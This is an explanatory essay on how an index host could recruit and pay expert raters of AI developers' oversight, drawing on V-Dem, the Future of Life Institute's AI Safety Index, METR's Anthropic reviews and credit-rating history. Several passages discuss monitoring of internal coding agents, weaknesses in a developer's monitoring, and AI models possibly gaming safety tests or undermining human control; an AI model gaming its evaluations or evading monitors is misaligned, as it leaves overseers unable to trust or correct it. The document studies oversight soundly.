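# Recruiting expert raters of AI oversight when most experts have ties to AI developers

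## What raters of AI oversight are asked to judge, and why their ties matter

Human oversight of an AI system means that people can monitor, correct and stop it. Several of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models (developers) promise this kind of oversight in published safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a company watches for and how it will respond. It is harder to establish whether a given company keeps that promise, since much depends on what people there would do in situations that have not arisen yet. Political scientists face the same difficulty when they measure whether elections are clean or courts are independent. They recruit experts, have each of them score a country on a fixed scale, and combine the scores. An organisation that did this for AI developers would be an index host, and its experts would be raters. Their combined scores would give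 each developer an oversight rating, which measures how well people can monitor, correct and stop its systems in practice.

Finding raters is difficult because people who know how a leading developer runs its systems have often learned it as the developer's employees, consultants or grant recipients, and some own its shares. Each such link is a tie because it gives the rater something to gain or lose from the developer's score. An index host that excludes all these people loses much of their knowledge, but if it admits them all, it has to persuade readers that the scores are credible.

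### Why a written procedure is not enough

Anyone can check whether a developer has a written shutdown procedure, but raters also have to judge whether the developer would follow it in practice. In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed to "fully shut down the relevant system" until it had a more targeted response. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, found that xAI's framework gave nobody defined authority to make such decisions and set up no body to audit them. They judged the company's danger thresholds "effectively non-binding". The reviewers also marked Meta down on whistleblowing. Its policy scored reasonably well on paper, but in their view the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other cases.

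A careful reader can also track how promises change. Google DeepMind wrote in the first version of its framework that it "would put on hold" further deployment or development in some circumstances. In the second version, its response "may involve" doing so, and the third contains no such commitment. The reader can tell from these texts that the wording weakened, but not whether anyone at the company would have stopped a product under the old wording or would refuse to under the new.

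The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, makes the same distinction for states. *Methodology* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) explains that some V-Dem indicators record the rules in a country's laws and others record how things work in practice. Where V-Dem has both, it builds its indices mainly on practice. A question about AI oversight in V-Dem's format might read as follows.

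> Suppose this developer's safety staff conclude that a widely used AI system must be switched off, but doing so would cost the company a large part of its revenue. Would the shutdown happen promptly?

- 0: No. Nobody has a working means of shutting the system down, or the company's leaders would refuse.
- 1: Probably not. A procedure exists, but leaders would usually overrule the safety staff or wait until the harm had become public.
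- 2: Sometimes. The company would act on clear evidence of grave danger. Where people disputed the evidence, revenue would usually win.
- 3: Probably. The company would shut the system down in most cases, though sometimes late or only in part.
- 4: Yes. Named people can shut the system down without asking the commercial side, and they would do it.

To choose a number, a rater needs to know who can give the order, whether anyone has given it, what the company lost as a result, and what happened afterwards to the person who gave it. Company documents may show who has the authority, but they seldom record the rest.

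Two honest raters can read the same file and disagree. The first notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, as the Future of Life Institute reported, and gives one of these companies a 1. The second once worked beside that company's safety team, watched it delay a launch, and gives the company a 3. Her memory of the delay is the kind of evidence the question calls for, but she also has friends at the company and may own shares in it. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these contributed to her score.

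### The democracy-index model

V-Dem has worked in this way since 2012. Its March 2026 dataset has 531 indicators of democracy, and the latest update covers 182 countries. Research assistants fill in facts such as election dates, while outside experts, about 85 per cent of them academics, answer the questions that call for evaluation. For example, experts rate violence between civilians around an election by picking one of five answers, which range from widespread violence with many deaths or refugees to none. Each answer includes a sentence or two of description, which gives experts a firmer basis for choosing than a number alone.

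The project aims for at least five experts for each question in each country and year. Its topics range from elections to the judiciary and the media, and few people know more than a handful of them, so it has engaged an average of 38 experts per country and more than 5,000 in total. Its managers considered over 30,000 names to find them. They look for documented expertise, willingness to spend time on a demanding task, a mix of professional backgrounds, and impartiality, which rules out people close to parties or governments. Experts receive a small payment and record their confidence in each rating on a scale from 1 to 100. A statistical model then combines the ratings, allowing for differences in how experts interpret answers such as "somewhat" and "not really".

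By default, V-Dem requires at least three of the five experts on a country to be its nationals or permanent residents, because Coppedge and colleagues want to avoid a Western or Northern slant. V-Dem is therefore looking for people who know a country well but aren't close to those who hold power in it. Most countries have such people; a law professor, for example, can know her country's courts thoroughly without working for the government. With AI developers, knowing the company well and being close to those who run it overlap much more, because a company has no equivalent of ordinary citizens, and most people who have seen its safety decisions from the inside were on its staff at the time.

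### The AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index is the closest existing exercise to a panel of this kind for AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition in July 2026. It covers nine companies: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, which they sorted into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (how ready a company is for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

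Most of the evidence is public and comes from the companies' technical reports and policies, research papers, safety test results, and press coverage up to 3 June 2026. The institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey about things they rarely publish, such as how they handle whistleblowers and what checks they apply when their own staff use new models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, but the other four companies did not.

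Seven reviewers did the grading, and the institute names them all:

- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley
- David Krueger, who works on AI alignment at the University of Montreal
- Tegan Maharaj, a machine-learning researcher at HEC Montréal
- Sharon Li, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison
- Yi Zeng, of Renmin University of China, who is also the founding dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing
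- Robert Trager, who directs Oxford's AI governance initiative
- Sneha Revanur, founder of the youth advocacy group Encode

The institute states that it selected them for their expertise and for the absence of conflicts of interest.

Each reviewer received the evidence for the domains that matched their field and gave every company a letter grade from A to F in each. Short descriptions explain what the grades mean. In existential safety, for instance, a C means a basic strategy with few measurable safeguards, and an F means no credible strategy. Reviewers could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute then took an unweighted average of the reviewers' grades in each domain, and did the same with the six domain scores. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic came first with 2.66, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral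 failed, with 0.65, 0.47 and 0.33.

When so few reviewers' grades are simply averaged, small differences in score are hard to interpret. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), gave OpenAI 2.31, a C+. The new score of 2.28 appears as a C in the scorecard but still as a C+ in the accompanying text. If five reviewers graded each of the six domains, one reviewer marking OpenAI a full letter lower in a single domain would reduce its overall score by 1/(5 × 6), or about 0.033, which is enough to explain the whole drop. The panel also gained a member between editions, and two indicators were added. Readers cannot distinguish these explanations from a real decline, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. V-Dem does the reverse, releasing its experts' individual ratings and withholding their names.

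The institute acknowledges several limits of its method. Companies control most of what they disclose, so reviewers struggle to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about good ones. The institute cannot verify what companies report and has to assume it is true. Safety culture, which is hard to document, may get less weight than it deserves. The institute also says that panel members' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments" and that their freedom to weight the indicators makes ratings somewhat less consistent. For the shutdown question, the reliance on documents is probably the most serious limit, since most of the evidence that would separate a 1 from a 3 is not public.

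Outside evaluators could gain access to much that only AI developers' staff see today. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators with "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same, according to the International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. If a developer could withdraw this access, evaluators who had it would have a tie to that developer.

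The Index also covers much more than oversight, with indicators on watermarks on AI output, user privacy, military contracts and signatures on voluntary codes. The indicator closest to oversight, on internal monitoring and control, covers whether a company can detect and prevent harmful behaviour by AI systems that its own staff use. Some of the evidence is concrete. OpenAI described a monitoring model that reviews the work of its internal coding agents and alerts the company to suspicious actions, while the institute found no public plan from xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral. But reviewers grade whole domains, so a single letter grade combines this indicator with three others, including a count of published safety research. No indicator specifically covers whether staff would stop a profitable system.

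### A host with a position

The Future of Life Institute does not accept donations from AI companies, according to its *Finances* page, so the Index does not depend on money from the companies it grades. But the institute is not neutral. In March 2023 it circulated an open letter calling for a six-month halt to AI training, and in October 2025 it organised a petition for a ban on superintelligence, AI that would outperform the best human minds, as Semafor reported in *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). Hardin (2026), the institute's press contact, lists Stuart Russell among the signatories in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Endorsing the petition is one of the Index's 37 indicators, so a company can earn credit for backing the institute's campaign, though reviewers are free to give the indicator no weight.

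Several of the reviewers share the institute's worries, as Axios observed in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Krueger, whom the Future of Life Institute quotes on the Index's web page, calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models for others to modify and run. The companies may deserve their low grades, and experts may worry about AI because they have studied it. But if these reviewers are too harsh, they will tend to be too harsh together, and a rule against ties to developers would not prevent that.

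A host that refuses industry donations can still have other ties to industry. Semafor reported in 2023 that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute and one of its five directors, had invested in Anthropic and other AI companies. He is subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors, and the reviewers, not the board, assign the grades.

### Conflict of interest, capture, shared bias and noise

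A rater has a conflict of interest when a tie gives her a stake in the score she assigns. A rater with $100,000 in a developer's shares would lose $5,000 if a bad score lowered the share price by 5 per cent. The term describes her situation rather than her conduct, so she has a conflict even if she gives the bad score. A stake can also favour a bad score, as it does for an employee of a rival developer.

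Rater capture is the drift of ratings toward the interests of those being rated, and it can happen even if every rater is honest. Suppose five raters answer the shutdown question for one developer with 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2, an average of 1.6. The two harshest raters then leave because they are tired of losing access to the company's staff. Two people who get on well with the company replace them and sincerely answer 3. The average rises to 2.4, although no rater has changed their mind and the company has not changed its practice.

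Noise is random error that differs from rater to rater. If individual answers typically miss the true value by one point in either direction, the average of five independent raters typically misses by about 0.45, and the average of twenty by about 0.22. Shared bias is error in the same direction across a group. If everyone on the panel scores the developer half a point too high, a true score of 2 comes out as 2.5 no matter how many raters there are.

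The two combine in a simple formula. Write *b* for the shared bias, *σ* for the typical size (standard deviation) of a single rater's random error, and *n* for the number of raters. If the random errors are independent, the expected squared error of the panel's average is

*b*² + *σ*²/*n*.

With *b* = 0.5 and *σ* = 1, the typical error (the square root of that sum) is 0.67 for five raters and 0.55 for twenty. Recruiting more raters will never bring it below 0.5.

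Ties matter more than ordinary carelessness mainly because raters who hold the same shares, or hope for jobs at the same few companies, are likely to lean the same way, while careless raters make different mistakes, which largely cancel. Because raters with shared ties also tend to agree with one another, their panel looks reliable.

The harm from biased ratings depends on which developers they favour. If raters are equally lenient toward every developer, all the scores rise and the ranking stays the same, which misleads readers who want to know whether any developer's oversight is adequate. Even a slight bias toward one developer can change the ranking when scores are close, as in the July 2026 Index, where Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87.

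An index host can handle raters' ties with one of three rules. A disclosure rule requires raters to declare their ties but still lets them rate. An exclusion rule keeps people with listed ties off the panel, and the Future of Life Institute's stated method of choosing reviewers comes closest to this. A mixed-panel rule allows experts with and without ties to take part, but the host limits the numbers, roles or votes of those with ties.

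## Counting the people able to judge and recording their ties

How much an exclusion rule would shrink the pool of raters depends on how many people can judge AI oversight and how many of them have no tie to a developer. If nearly all of these people work at the companies, a host that excludes experts with ties will have almost nobody left to ask. The available figures only partly support that premise. Many people outside the companies have technical skill, but few of them have seen how a developer works from the inside.

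### How many experts there are

According to an informal count from 2025, about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, in some 70 organisations, with another 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The compiler looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made an intuitive guess. The compiler's totals for 2022 were 300 for technical work and 100 for the rest. If the technical side kept growing at the compiler's estimated rate of 21 per cent a year, it would have about 730 people in 2026.

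The count is probably too low, especially for company staff. It included 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind, but one reader put the team at more than 40, and another was surprised at how few people were listed for Anthropic. The compiler had included only teams that work full time on safety or on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and conceded that companies may have many other staff who work on safety some of the time. A third reader noticed that each revision had also raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the true total might be 50 to 100 per cent higher than the current count, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. One mistake made the count too high, because the spreadsheet listed the same organisation twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other.

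Whether the count covers the right people matters more to an index host than whether the total is 600 or 1,200. The count would omit an engineer who manages the permissions of a company's coding agents, even though that engineer knows a lot about whether anyone can stop the agents. Many of the interpretability researchers it includes have never watched a company decide on a launch.

V-Dem considered about six names for every expert it engaged. At that rate, a host that wanted 40 raters would need about 240 names, more than a fifth of the 1,100 people in the count.

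The usual evidence that expertise sits inside companies is that companies build the models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and academia produced one. The research group Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, so this is not a census. The developers of 80 of the 95 did not release their training code. These figures show who builds AI and who can inspect it closely, but they don't show who can judge it.

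Figures on where new AI PhDs find work come closer, because they track people. In 2024, 288 of the 442 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who went into industry, academia or government chose industry, or 65 per cent. (The share is 63 per cent if graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or doing something else are included.) In 2022, 280 of 362 chose industry, or 77 per cent. The number entering industry barely changed between those years, while the number entering academia rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI treats this as evidence against a "brain drain" from universities, but industry still takes about twice as many new PhDs as academia. "Industry" also covers far more than the handful of companies an oversight index would rate, so the share of new PhDs who join one of those companies must be well below 65 per cent.

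Universities are another large source of potential raters. The United States and Canada had over 6,600 faculty in computer science, computer engineering and information in 2024–25, nearly two-thirds of them on the tenure track. Most don't study AI oversight, though a fair number could presumably learn to assess a safety test or a monitoring plan. They would still have to find out what AI companies do in practice.

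### Skill and access

A rater's general skill is the ability to assess evidence about AI systems, for example by recognising that a test was too easy or that a monitoring system would miss slow sabotage. Access is knowledge of what a particular developer does in private. A professor may have a great deal of skill and no access, and the reverse may be true of an office manager at OpenAI.

Raters can answer some questions largely through skill. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models and companies' claims about their risks, worked with Epoch AI on MirrorCode, a test in which AI agents must recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), current agents can complete tasks of this kind that would take people weeks. An outsider needs a model and computing power to run such a test, but doesn't need to enter the company.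 Nobody has a comparable test for whether a company's managers would switch off a profitable product.

METR's review of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 shows how much access can change a skilled outsider's view. In August Anthropic had published a report on the risks of its models and kept a fuller version for internal use, which three METR staff members read. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But after seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Because monitoring is part of oversight, an equally skilled rater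 who had read only the public report would probably have scored Anthropic too high. Access made the judgment harsher in this case, although people sometimes assume that insiders are lenient.

The three had fairly shallow access, since they worked from a single document. For a later review of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the company supplied "extensive other non-public data" as well, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had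 not expected much acceleration. He adds that someone looking only at released models could still have argued that the pace had hardly changed, but that data on unreleased models ruled this out.

Access came with conditions. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, though it removed nothing. For the November review, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR had the right to tell readers when redactions affected its findings. METR told readers that the review left out some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's conclusions about risk without seeing all the findings behind them.

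Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, had raised the wider problem in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that safety standards cannot develop from opaque judgment. In her view, the field has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control, and good results on companies' own tests may only mean that training taught the models to game them. This also makes recruiting harder, because a host cannot set candidates an exam when nobody knows the answers to the most important questions.

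Inside knowledge also goes out of date. Someone who left a company in 2024 never saw the monitoring it uses in 2026. A host should therefore keep two records for each candidate, one of general skill and one of what the candidate has seen at each developer and when.

### A register of ties

The AI Safety Index offers a starting point for recording ties. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies which outside organisations had tested their latest model before release, and whether each tester had financial or governance ties to the company or a material commercial dependency on it. OpenAI answered that METR and the American and British governments' AI testing institutes had none of the three. It listed Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio as free of governance ties, but did not list them as free of financial ties or commercial dependency. Google DeepMind said that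 it pays its testers and that the payments do not depend on their conclusions.

OpenAI also gives its testers free credits for using its models. It doesn't regard these as a financial incentive, because testers spend them mainly on the tests. That view is reasonable for an organisation that only tests OpenAI's models. But a university lab that relied on the credits for its own research would lose something valuable if they stopped. The host should record the credits in both cases and decide afterwards whether they matter.

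The survey covers organisations, but raters are individuals, so a register of their ties also needs entries for their savings, spouses and careers. The table shows which way each tie would tend to push a score for the developer being rated.

| Tie | What the rater could gain or lose | Likely push |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | Job, bonus, promotion, standing with colleagues | Up |
| Shares and options | Value of the holding, including shares not yet received or promised to charity | Up |
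| Consulting | Fees and the chance of more work | Up |
| Evaluation contracts | Income of the rater's employer, and perhaps the rater's own post | Up |
| Research grants from the developer | Staff, equipment, the next grant | Up |
| Model access and computing credits | Early or deeper access, free use of models | Up |
| Family | A partner's or close relative's pay, shares or position | Up |
| Past employment | Unsold shares, friendships, old grievances, penalties for criticism | Either |
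| Expected job | An offer, or a good name with a likely employer | Up |
| Grants from funders who rely on developers' staff | The employer's budget | Up |
| Ties to a rival developer | Any of the above, at a company that gains when this one does badly | Down |
| Ties to critics | Donors, followers and reputation at a group that campaigns against the developer | Down |
| Ties to litigants | Damages, or fees as an expert witness | Usually down |

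The host needs the developer's name, the dates and a rough amount for each entry. Without amounts, the register will list nearly everyone, because most stock-market funds hold Alphabet and Meta, and so almost any professor with a pension owns a little of both. If 4 per cent of a $200,000 pension is in Alphabet, a 5 per cent fall in the share price costs the professor $400, which is unlikely to sway their judgment. An engineer with $2 million in unsold shares would lose $100,000 from the same fall.

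An evaluation contract can matter more to a small organisation than its dollar value suggests. Suppose a nonprofit with ten staff and an income of $2 million receives $600,000 from one developer. Losing the contract would cost it 30 per cent of its income, or about three jobs. A rater employed there may own no shares in the developer and may never have been paid by it directly, but her job may depend on the developer's goodwill.

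The host has to ask about raters' family ties as well as their employers. Mother Jones mentions that Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. OpenAI can truthfully list METR as independent, so a survey about organisations would miss this connection. The marriage doesn't indicate how she would score the company.

Past employment can bias a rater's scores in either direction. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, then resigned in protest at its safety culture. Zvi quotes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* as saying he was joining a parade of former colleagues. Robinson knows a lot about how the company handles safety, but OpenAI could fairly say that he has a public position to defend.

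Other former employees have signed agreements not to disparage the company, like the one that Meta enforced. These agreements can distort a panel even if every member scores honestly, because the most critical former employees may decline to take part for fear of a lawsuit. The host should ask about such agreements when inviting people and record why anyone declines.

Expected jobs are the hardest tie to document, because the rater may not have applied for anything yet. This tie could affect many academics, since one study found that a quarter of AI researchers at five top-ranked institutions moved to industry. A host can ask about applications, offers and talks during the past year, but it can't ask a postdoctoral researcher to list every company she might like to work for.

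A register should record ties to critics of AI developers in the same way as ties to developers. David Krueger, one of the AI Safety Index's reviewers, founded Evitable, a nonprofit that commentators group with campaigners for a pause in AI development. Another reviewer, Robert Trager, regularly advises government and industry leaders, according to his biography in the Index. Neither fact shows a conflict of interest in the sense the institute meant when it chose the panel. A register would let readers see which companies Trager has advised, whether any of them paid him, and who funds Evitable.

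Fewer experts have ties through litigation, but their number is growing. Families have brought many wrongful-death claims against OpenAI, Google and other companies over chatbots' alleged role in suicides. A researcher paid to testify for the plaintiffs would find it awkward to give the defendant a high score for oversight while the case is under way, and one testifying for the company would find it awkward to give it a low score.

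The supply of evaluators without ties to AI developers may soon shrink further. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies may well hire from the small group of testers they already use. In their answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all named Apollo Research as a tester, and OpenAI and Meta also named Irregular and SecureBio. Every auditor who signs such a contract acquires a tie to a developer while gaining inside knowledge that an index host would want.

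### Money from developers' staff

Grants can tie a rater to a developer that has never paid her or her employer. Anthropic is the main case, because many of its staff hold valuable shares, care about AI safety and plan to give much of their money away. All seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* values those pledges at about $37.8 billion, based on the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. That is nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety work, has ever given away. Anthropic has since filed for a stock-market listing, which would let more of its staff sell shares. The company has also made a 5 per cent stock contribution to a public benefit fund. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists this among the costly steps that Anthropic's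 chief executive cites in the company's defence.

Donations from Anthropic's staff could reach the people who check the company's work. Holden Karnofsky, who led the writing of Anthropic's current safety policy, has acknowledged that its employees could be "a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might serve as outside reviewers. The policy requires reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic, but it is unclear whether a grant from an employee's charitable fund counts as one. The field is also closely connected. Karnofsky, for example, is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's co-founders, and he co-founded the organisation that became Coefficient Giving.

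Suppose a nonprofit has a budget of $3 million and gets 40 per cent of it from a grantmaking fund. A third of the fund's money comes from one developer's staff, so they indirectly supply $400,000 of the nonprofit's budget. If a bad oversight rating lowered the developer's share price by 5 per cent and the staff's donations fell in proportion, the nonprofit would lose $20,000. If the staff took offence and stopped giving, it would lose all $400,000. The risk of offending donors therefore matters far more than the share price, and a host should ask how much say the donors have over individual grants.

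Organisations treat this money very differently. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it has been stricter. Epoch AI accepts money from the large developers. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI, three other safety nonprofits, had no published policy on donations from developers' employees. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, so journalists are part of this network too.

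Donors may also change who can afford to be an expert. Transformer expects that little of the Anthropic money will go to PauseAI, Evitable or MIRI, among the companies' harsher critics, and that more will go to groups that run evaluations or do alignment research. If so, the evaluation and alignment groups will hire and train more people. In ten years a host might find a much larger pool of experts, most of whom began their careers on money from developers' staff, though they could all be sincere.

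Some employees who hold shares say that the money hardly affects their thinking, and that living and working among colleagues who share their outlook affects them far more. People judge their own motives poorly, so their claim about money is weak evidence. The influence of colleagues is plausible, and it is a problem for any register of ties because a host can record a shareholding or a grant but has no practical way to record friendships.

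### What studies of AI research find

Researchers have measured industry funding of AI research more often than its effect on experts' conclusions. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, identified the funders of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences using the papers' acknowledgements. Companies funded 4 per cent of the papers in 2016, 11 per cent in 2020 and 9 per cent in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10 per cent and public or nonprofit bodies about 51 per cent. The true shares may be higher, because the figures include only acknowledged funders.

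They also cite an earlier study with a far larger number, in which 59 per cent of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to a big technology company. The two studies cover different papers, and the earlier one counts any tie of any author, while the other counts money for the paper itself.

The larger number does not mean that 59 per cent of the experts had ties. If each author independently had a 20 per cent chance of a tie, a paper with four authors would have at least one tied author with probability

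1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59.

Co-authors often share employers and funders, so their ties are not independent. The share of individuals with ties was therefore probably above 20 per cent, but it could still have been well below 59 per cent. A host that wants to know what proportion of its candidates have ties will have to check each candidate.

Choosing raters by citation count can also unintentionally favour people with industry funding. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12 per cent of industry-funded papers reached a high citation level, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. Given the funding shares for the same years, industry funded about 30 per cent of the highly cited papers but only 10 per cent of all papers. A host that recruited researchers who wrote highly cited papers would therefore triple the share of industry-funded people on its list. Companies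 may be good at picking strong researchers, and the study can't separate that from any advantage the money brings.

Funding can shape a field without changing anyone's mind. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which companies fund researchers whose views already suit them and don't interfere in their work. Those researchers publish more, win promotion and train students. This is rater capture across a whole discipline, and a host could reproduce it among its own raters by recruiting the most prominent researchers.

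Bak-Coleman and colleagues also point to choices that look like ordinary technical judgment. Meta's researchers used a lenient statistical threshold when they measured the benefits of its platform for well-being, while studies of possible harm around the 2020 US election, on which Meta collaborated, used stricter corrections. A rater who has to decide whether a company would act on "clear evidence" can likewise be strict or lenient about what counts as clear.

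The direct evidence that funding shifts findings comes from other industries. Studies funded by drug and device makers report better results for their products, and scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer. AI seems likely to be similar, but these studies do not show whether experts with ties to AI developers rate oversight more generously, or by how much.

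### Sifting 200 candidates

Suppose a host lists 200 people with enough general skill to rate AI oversight (all numbers here are invented). Of the 200, 90 have inside access, meaning that within the past three years they have seen firsthand how at least one developer monitors, corrects or stops its systems. The host then excludes candidates with ties to developers, one kind of tie at a time. Many candidates have several ties, and the host removes each person at the first one that applies.

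| Whom the host excludes, in addition to those above | Candidates left | With inside access |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 90 |
| Current staff of a developer | 150 | 45 |
| Holders of a developer's shares or options | 130 | 29 |
| People with fees, contracts or grants from a developer in the past three years | 96 | 15 |
| People whose partner or close relative works for a developer or owns its shares | 90 | 14 |
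| Former staff, and people seeking a job at a developer | 74 | 6 |
| Users of free model access or credits | 50 | 2 |
| People whose employer relies on donations from developers' staff | 30 | 0 |
| Campaigners against developers, and people with a stake in a lawsuit | 20 | 0 |

Whether 20 or 74 candidates are enough depends on the size of the panel. For nine developers with five raters each, where every rater covers three developers, the host needs 9 × 5 / 3 = 15 raters. If one in four people accepts, it needs to invite 60 candidates. Excluding former staff and job-seekers would leave 74 people, of whom about 18 would accept, enough to fill the panel. Also excluding users of free access would reduce the expected number of acceptances to 12 or 13, which is too few.

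People with inside access run out much earlier. After the host excludes only current staff and shareholders, 29 people with access remain and about seven would accept, fewer than one per developer. The number falls this fast because the example assumes that people usually gain access through a job or a contract. METR's reviewers are an exception in that Anthropic does not pay them, but they still depend on it for access.

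A host would lose fewer candidates if it ignored ties below a minimum value. Suppose that 14 of the 34 people with fees, contracts or grants received less than $5,000, that 16 of the 24 users of free access had credits worth less than $1,000, and that none of these 30 has any other tie. Ignoring these small sums would leave the host with 50 candidates instead of 20, still short of the 60 it needs. Developers could also slow the fall in the right-hand column by letting more outsiders in.

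## Deciding who pays and chooses the raters: lessons from credit rating agencies

A host that has found enough candidates still has to pay them, and the payment can create a new tie. Credit rating agencies are the best-studied example. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and since the 1970s borrowers have paid for most of these judgments. Researchers can measure the effect on the ratings because some borrowers later fail to repay. Oversight ratings have no comparable check, so an index host has to learn from fields where errors eventually become apparent.

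### How borrowers came to pay for their ratings

A company that borrows by selling bonds is called the issuer. Credit rating agencies grade bonds from AAA, the safest, to D, which means the issuer has defaulted (failed to pay). Each step on the scale, such as from A− to A, is called a notch. Investors accept lower interest on highly rated bonds, and many pension funds are allowed to hold only bonds rated BBB− or better. Issuers therefore want high ratings, while investors want accurate ones.

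In 1909 John Moody published a book of letter grades for American railroad bonds. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2023), in *The Value of Ratings*, found that public information largely explained his grades and that the grades had no regulatory force. Even so, when he graded a bond lower than its market price implied, its yield (the return investors demand) rose. An oversight index that relies mostly on public documents might affect developers in a similar way.

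Agencies at first charged the people who used their ratings, which works only if customers don't pass the ratings on. They switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s, just as cheap photocopying was spreading (Becker and Milbourn, 2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*). By early 2008 Standard & Poor's (S&P) was charging companies up to 0.0425 per cent of a bond's value, or $212,500 on a $500 million bond, with a minimum of $67,500. Agencies also consider an issuer's confidential information only if the issuer pays.

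Moody's and S&P, the two largest agencies, began charging issuers in 1970 and July 1974 respectively. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used this gap to estimate the effect of issuer payment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Changes in the economy can't explain this, because they would have affected both agencies' ratings of the same bond.

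The average increase in S&P's ratings was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the yield by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Something other than the fees might have changed at S&P in 1974, but that would not easily explain why its ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

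The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that payment by issuers gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than payment by investors or governments would. Even in the mortgage markets that collapsed in 2008, securities with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This shows that the ratings put securities in roughly the right order, but all of them could still have been too high. The order would have been little help to an investor who needed to know whether an AAA security was safe enough to hold.

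Investors who pay for ratings have interests of their own. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulated investors like such upgrades because they can then hold these more profitable bonds while setting aside less capital. Similarly, a donor who pays for an oversight index may want harsh scores to support a campaign, and a government may want good scores for its own country's developers.

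### Fees that depend on the answer

Fees put especially strong pressure on rating agencies in the market for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. When borrowers default, the lowest tranche loses money first and the AAA tranche last. The bank that arranges the sale wants a large AAA tranche because investors pay more for it.

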